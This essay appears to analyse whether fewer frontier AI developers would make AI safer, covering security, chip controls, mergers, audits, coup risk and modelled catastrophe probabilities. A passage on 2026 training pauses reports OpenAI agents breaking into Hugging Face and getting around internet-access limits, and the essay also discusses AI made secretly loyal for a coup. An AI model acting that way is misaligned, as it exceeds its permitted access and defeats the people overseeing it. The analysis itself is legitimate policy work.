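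Whether level 3 is enough depends on whom it is meant to stop. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers it appropriate for current models, since criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them. But the thieves most likely to become viable contenders are states, and stopping them would take level 4 or 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to make level 5 achievable, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of the requirements for that level.

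Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible. It could take years of extreme effort, and companies would lose many of their best researchers, because more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. If they are right, security can't keep China, the country best placed to compete with the United States, out of the race.

Protecting methods is harder still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that someone can pass on a valuable insight in a brief conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. Against the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. These measures would slow the leader too. A 10 percent slowdown for two years would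 shorten its lead by 2.4 months, so the measures would protect the lead on balance only if they prevented leaks that would have shortened it by more.

### Limits on distillation and chips

In July 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation itself. Nobody could enforce a ban, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk expects that ending the fraud would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

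Fedasiuk also objects that if American companies could make models that nobody could distil, this would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. Someone who wants a small field might see that as a reason to make such models.

Governments can control chips more easily than they can control a model's answers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers obtain a licence naming the buyer of each advanced chip, and that inspectors check that the chips are at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its own location from the time signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. If the chip had crossed a forbidden border, it could switch itself off.

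Such controls limit how much a follower can spend on computing. In the earlier calculation with shared methods, cutting a follower's budget from a third to a tenth of the leader's more than doubled its lag. Chip controls also make stolen weights less useful. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

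### Mergers and joint projects

Two mergers can leave the same number of contenders but very different gaps between them, depending on which companies merge. Suppose two leading companies each have 1 unit of computing power and a third has 0.5. On the same assumptions about shared methods, the third is 3.5 months behind. If the two leaders merge and pool their computing power, the third has a quarter as much and falls 7.1 months behind. If one of the leaders merges with the third company instead, the new company has 1.5 units and leads the other by about two months.

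A national project would go further by bringing a country's leading developers under one programme. An international project could do the same for several countries, and its members would have less reason to fear losing because they would share the results. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

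In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor, and the leader would gain OpenAI's staff and possibly its computers. But the condition works badly in a close race. If a rival meets it when OpenAI is six months behind, and both continue at the same speed, OpenAI will meet it six months later and could argue that the rival should help it instead. OpenAI also decides which rivals are safety-conscious enough, and the promise doesn't bind anyone else. The promise would be most useful if one careful project were years ahead, but then OpenAI would have little chance of winning anyway.

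### A cautious public developer

A government could instead build its own AI and put safety first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this could reduce risk even though it adds a contender. The government would also compete with the firms already in the race for chips and researchers, which might slow them a little. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the goal of keeping the field small, and it suggests that the kind of contender can matter more than the number.

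### How the instruments compare

The table compares the likely effects of each instrument. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries are judgements based on the models and cases described so far.

| Instrument | Does it cut the number of contenders? | Does it widen the gap? | Does it raise the prize for being first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights and methods | It prevents new ones but removes none | Yes, unless it slows the leader too much | Yes, because a lead lasts longer |
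| Limits on distillation | Rarely | Yes, probably by months | Slightly |
| Chip export controls | Yes, among countries that can't make their own chips | Yes, while the controls hold | Yes, for companies that can still buy chips |
| Merger of companies | Yes, by one | Only if the leader takes part or the merged company moves well ahead | Less for the partners, more against outsiders |
| National project | Yes at home, no abroad | Probably | Yes, since national power is at stake |
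| International project | Yes, if the main countries join | Yes, over outsiders | No, if members share the results |
| OpenAI's promise | By one at most, and late | Yes, if the project it assists is in front | Little change |
| Cautious public developer | No, it adds one | Only if it takes the lead | No, if it shares the results |

Most measures that protect a leader also make the lead more valuable. In the earlier example, where rivals copied the leader's technology after two years on average, halving the rate of copying would raise the value of the lead by 71 percent, but the chance of completing six months of safety work without a leak would rise only from 78 to 88 percent. Developers would thus have a much stronger reason to race for first place, while the winner's position would be only moderately safer. A government could offset the added incentive to race by making the winner share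 its profits, as under a windfall clause.

### Objections and replies

A national policy may shrink the field at home but not worldwide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and no single government can close them all. Defenders of the policy can reply that few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier, and that many would need American chips. This argument is good for most countries but weak for China, which has its own researchers and chip industry.

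The leader may also use a protected lead to go faster. The same paper objects that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. As Barnett and Scher note, it began partly because of fears that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb in July. The war with Japan was still going on, which gave the United States another reason to continue. The best reply is that a lead lets the leader be cautious without falling behind, even if it doesn't guarantee caution. In the 2013 model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a wider lead makes the leader safer, but only because the leader suffers from a disaster along with everyone else, and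 a government that doesn't believe in the danger lacks that motive.

Secrecy can slow safety research that would help every developer. Researchers can't check work they can't see, and the public can't debate risks it doesn't know about. Developers could publish their safety findings and keep the rest secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that countries might collaborate on safety research even if they agree on nothing else, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. But safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which later made ChatGPT a useful product.

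Exclusion may also provoke the rivals it is meant to hold back. The paper doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, and warns that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bitter enemies have cooperated on dangerous technology before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. This is a convincing defence of keeping AI from terrorists, but not of keeping it from China, since China would have no reason to cooperate with its own exclusion.

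### How leading developers have used their leads

Companies have more often used a lead to delay a release than to slow development. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. These delays gave people time to test models and prepare defences, but there is no sign that either company stopped working on stronger models.

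The pauses of 2026 did affect training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access in September, the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering any other training or use that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

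Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and eight days later 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). The companies must have started work on these models well before OpenAI's pauses, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of them.

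OpenAI didn't have a clear lead when it paused. On an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, its best model was level with Anthropic's in early September and behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by the end of the month. OpenAI paused because of specific incidents, which suggests that a developer can stop for a few weeks even in a close race. The argument for a small field concerns much longer pauses, and there is no known case of a leading AI developer giving up six months of progress for safety work.

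## The risks of a small field, and how to weigh them

A smaller field might give developers time for safety work, but fewer of them would control the most capable AI. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought compares merging all Western AGI development into one project with keeping several. It guesses that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very uncertain. The question is difficult partly because concentration can do harm in several unrelated ways.

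### Seizing power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse to help. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup easier because the project could keep its best systems to itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its best to keep up. The people in charge could also make an AI secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

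But with more developers, more people might attempt a coup. If all developers are equally likely to try, going from two developers to three makes a successful coup less likely only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success by more than a third. It probably does if all three have similar systems, because two could resist the other. It may not if one is far ahead, because even four rivals could do little to stop a developer with a two-year lead. A wide lead therefore gives a developer time for safety work but also makes it easier for that developer to seize power.

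### Fewer checks and fewer attempts at safety

Competitors have the skill to examine each other's claims and a commercial reason to do so. Suppose each rival independently has a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden fault in a developer's AI. With three developers, each has two rivals, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is 64 percent. That chance falls to 40 percent with two developers and to zero with one, so losing the last rival lowers the chance of exposure more than losing the one before.

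Competition can also improve safety. Forethought suggests that developers may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can probably tell when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not whether its successor will be hard to control, so they put less pressure on developers to prevent the more serious danger.

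With fewer developers, there may also be fewer independent attempts to solve the safety problem. If each developer has a 30 percent chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent with three developers and 51 percent with two. The others benefit only if the successful developer shares its method. A merger doesn't have to reduce the number of attempts, since the new company can keep both research teams, although its managers may be tempted to back only one approach.

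### Everyone relying on the same model

Suppose 100 banks depend on AI, and each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that stops every bank using it. If all the banks use one model, they have a 1 percent chance per year of all stopping. If they are split equally among four models with independent faults, it is more likely that at least some banks stop, but the chance that all four models fail in the same year is one in 100 million. On average, one bank a year stops in both cases. Concentration is worse because customers can switch to another bank when 25 banks stop, but not when all of them do.

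However, different models may share faults, because developers may have built them in similar ways and a model trained on another's answers may have learned its mistakes too. A small field at the frontier also doesn't force everyone to use the same model, because banks can use older or open-weight models for work that doesn't require the best.

### Higher prices

In the worked example of free entry, going from three firms to two raises the price from 2.00 to 2.67 and cuts sales by 11 percent. Customers lose about a fifth of what they gain from the market, but the total benefit to firms and customers falls by only 2 percent, because most of the customers' loss becomes profit for the two remaining firms. Forethought considers such a transfer from users to developers a loss of power as well as money, since people who can't use advanced AI may have much less control over their lives than those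 who can.

### Project Glasswing and unequal access to defence

When a developer restricts access to a model, it also decides who can use the model for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The 13 were the launch partners, which included Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May.

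Mosk counted the software flaws that became public at each firm every month, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Mosk assumed that without Glasswing, the counts in both groups would have changed by the same proportion. On that assumption, access raised the number of disclosed flaws by about 120 percent, or 36 more per firm each month. The number of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times what it would have been. Firms repaired flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, so the extra work doesn't seem to have caused delays.

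A comparison with 26 large firms outside China showed a much smaller gain, about 40 percent, which was only marginally significant by the usual test. That comparison had to stop in May because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, possibly including some of the 26. It therefore covers only two months after the launch, when the effect in the main comparison was still growing. The Chinese firms are also much smaller and disclose flaws under different rules. Together, the results are fairly convincing evidence that there was a gain, but they don't reliably establish its size.

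The additional disclosures don't seem to have led to more attacks. The number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited didn't change measurably compared with the 26 firms. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk also couldn't observe how many flaws remained or whether users installed the repairs.

The study shows that the excluded firms did worse relative to the others, but not that they became worse off. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch than before, so there is no sign that they became worse at finding them. They could still have suffered if attackers had turned to them as easier targets, but six months is too short to tell. Before the launch, the first evidence that attackers had exploited a flaw in a Chinese firm's product typically appeared 175 days after the flaw became public.

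Some other firms without access probably benefited. Companies pay independent researchers to report flaws in their code. After the launch, researchers who had specialised in the code of the firms with access reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China.

One advantage of a larger field is that a firm can try another developer if one turns it away. But this helps only if the developers have different rules. The Chinese firms couldn't use the leading American models from any developer, and the Chinese models available to them were well behind.

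### Can oversight replace competitors?

Supporters of a small field can reply that having several developers doesn't guarantee any checks. Rivals may share a blind spot, depend on the same chip supplier or prefer not to expose a fault that their own systems also have. In the earlier example, if two rivals always notice the same things, the chance of exposing a fault is 40 percent rather than 64, so the second rival adds nothing. Forethought also expects AGI projects to work closely with the American government no matter how many there are. This reply holds to the extent that developers resemble each other, and it also applies to independent attempts at safety.

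People who favor a small field can also point out that Forethought argues against a single project, whereas a field of two still has competition, a second supplier and a second safety team. This answers much of the worry about coups as long as the two developers have similar capabilities. But a field of two can easily become a field of one if the developers merge, one goes bankrupt, or one pulls far ahead. The rising cost of training makes all of these more likely.

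A more ambitious reply is that outside evaluators and auditors could replace the missing rivals. Suppose a field of two adds an auditor with a 40 percent chance of finding the hidden fault. The total chance of exposure is then 64 percent, the same as with three developers. If there is a one-in-four chance that the developer or the government silences the auditor when it matters, the total falls to 58 percent. Forethought similarly objects that built-in checks are a matter of policy and so are easier to reverse than competition, which a company must respond to to survive. The White House Accord partly supports this objection because, as Gan notes, it contains no penalties. Audits would be a better substitute for rivals if the law required them and the developer could neither choose nor dismiss the auditor.

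Shared control would divide the power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores whether governments should develop AGI together. If five governments all had to approve each important use, no single government could use the system to seize power. But if each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good decision, at least one would block it 23 percent of the time. Requiring approval from any four of the five would reduce that to 2 percent, and a would-be dictator would still have to win over four governments. Such a project would also need members that trust each other enough to share their best technology, and the United States and China currently don't.

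### How much added risk would cancel the gain

In Gan's main scenario, going from three racing labs to two lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. If the main danger of a smaller field is a permanent dictatorship, and that would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, then the change is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than 22 percentage points.

This allowance is larger than it sounds, because a permanent dictatorship is possible only if no AI catastrophe happens first. With two labs, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 47 percent, and concentration would have to turn almost half of those cases into dictatorships to cancel the gain from a smaller field.

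The table shows how the allowance changes in other cases. The figures for the last two rows come from solving Gan's equations for two labs.

| Case | Risk with three labs | Risk with two labs | Added risk that cancels the gain | As a share of outcomes without an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 75% | 53% | 22 points | 47% |
| Each lab adds its own hazard | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 44% |
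| The prize doubles when one lab leaves | 75% | 62% | 13 points | 34% |
| Lower baseline risk | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 12% |

The prize may grow when one of three labs leaves, because the remaining two have more to win from each other. In Gan's model, the larger prize makes them race harder, which removes much of the benefit of having fewer labs. If the prize were unlimited, two labs would run a risk of about 74 percent, and almost none of that benefit would remain.

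A lower baseline risk changes the answer more. In the last row, the smaller field stops being worthwhile if it turns about one in eight of the outcomes without an AI catastrophe into dictatorships, compared with almost one in two in the main scenario. Two people could agree about the danger of a dictatorship and still disagree about how many labs there should be, because one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does.

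The two disasters may not be equally bad. If a permanent dictatorship were twice as bad as an AI catastrophe, the allowance in the main scenario would fall from 22 points to 11. If it were half as bad, the allowance would rise to 44 points, nearly all of the 47 that remain. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would kill everyone may prefer almost any dictatorship, because people would survive and might one day overthrow it. But a dictatorship that used AI to detect every opponent might never fall, and could cause great suffering for as long as it lasted.

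The calculation also treats the two risks as unrelated. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that one may rise as the other falls, since learning that AI is unlikely to take over could raise the probability of catastrophic misuse by people. A dictator needs AI that reliably obeys, and such AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Evidence that AI is easy to control would therefore weaken the case for a small field by both reducing its benefit and increasing the danger from whoever controls the AI.

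In Gan's equations, a single lab with no rivals would develop as slowly as labs do under a common rule, and its risk would be only 6 percent. The allowance would be 69 points. But an American monopoly would still have Chinese rivals, and Forethought expects that creating such a monopoly would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the lab's weights. The risk would then be well above 6 percent. The arguments about coups are also strongest for a single lab.

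None of these results shows whether going from three labs to two is right. Gan's 75 percent is illustrative, and nobody has a measured estimate of how much the change would add to the risk of a dictatorship. The break-even is useful mainly for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. For example, anyone who puts the baseline risk at 25 percent and expects the change to add 15 percentage points of equally bad risk should oppose it.

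### Options between a small field and an unrestricted one

The break-even compares a smaller field with doing nothing, but other policies could also lower the risk. The table shows Gan's results for several of them and one more solution of the same equations, for two labs with audits. In the rows with audits, every lab spends 25 percent of its computing on safety.

| Policy | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
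|---|---|
| Three labs, no restrictions | 75% |
| Two labs, no restrictions | 53% |
| Three labs with audits | 54% |
| Two labs with audits | 39% |
| Three labs under a common speed rule, with at most a year's delay | 47% |
| Three labs under a common speed rule, with no limit on the delay | 6% |

Auditing three labs reduces the risk almost as much as removing one of them, and leaves all three to check each other. A speed rule that delays labs by at most a year reduces the risk slightly more than removing one. So if governments can enforce either policy, they can reduce the risk about as much as a smaller field would, without concentrating power further.

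A few developers under strong oversight would be safer than a few without it, as the result for two labs with audits shows. Auditors would have fewer companies to inspect and could examine each more thoroughly. But society would depend heavily on the auditors' honesty, because few rival developers would be there to notice what the auditors missed.

If many developers followed a common speed rule, the field would keep most of the advantages of competition, including lower prices and several independent attempts at safety. But the rule becomes harder to enforce with each added developer. If each lab adds its own hazard, total risk also rises with the number of labs, even under the rule. At a pace that gives three labs a combined risk of 6 percent, six labs would have a combined risk of about 11 percent. Whoever enforces the rule would also gain a good deal of power, though less than someone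 who controlled the AI itself, because an inspector who can stop a training run can't use the model to stage a coup.

Developers could also keep their weights private but let almost anyone pay to use their models. Far more organisations could then use the models for defence than could under Glasswing, and developers could still cut off customers who misused a model. Commey notes that this arrangement also lets developers control who may use their models and at what price, and may let them read what customers type.

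Commey's model can include sudden losses under this kind of controlled access, such as a security breach at the developer, its capture by political interests, or the failure of many services at once. But the baseline sets them to zero, so it may make controlled access look better than it is. Wide access also does little to slow a race or prevent a coup, because the developer can still keep its newest model private.

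If many companies can't agree on a speed rule, a smaller field with audits becomes more attractive. But a government can relax a speed rule once safety research has caught up, while it would struggle to recreate a competitor that merged with a rival years earlier.
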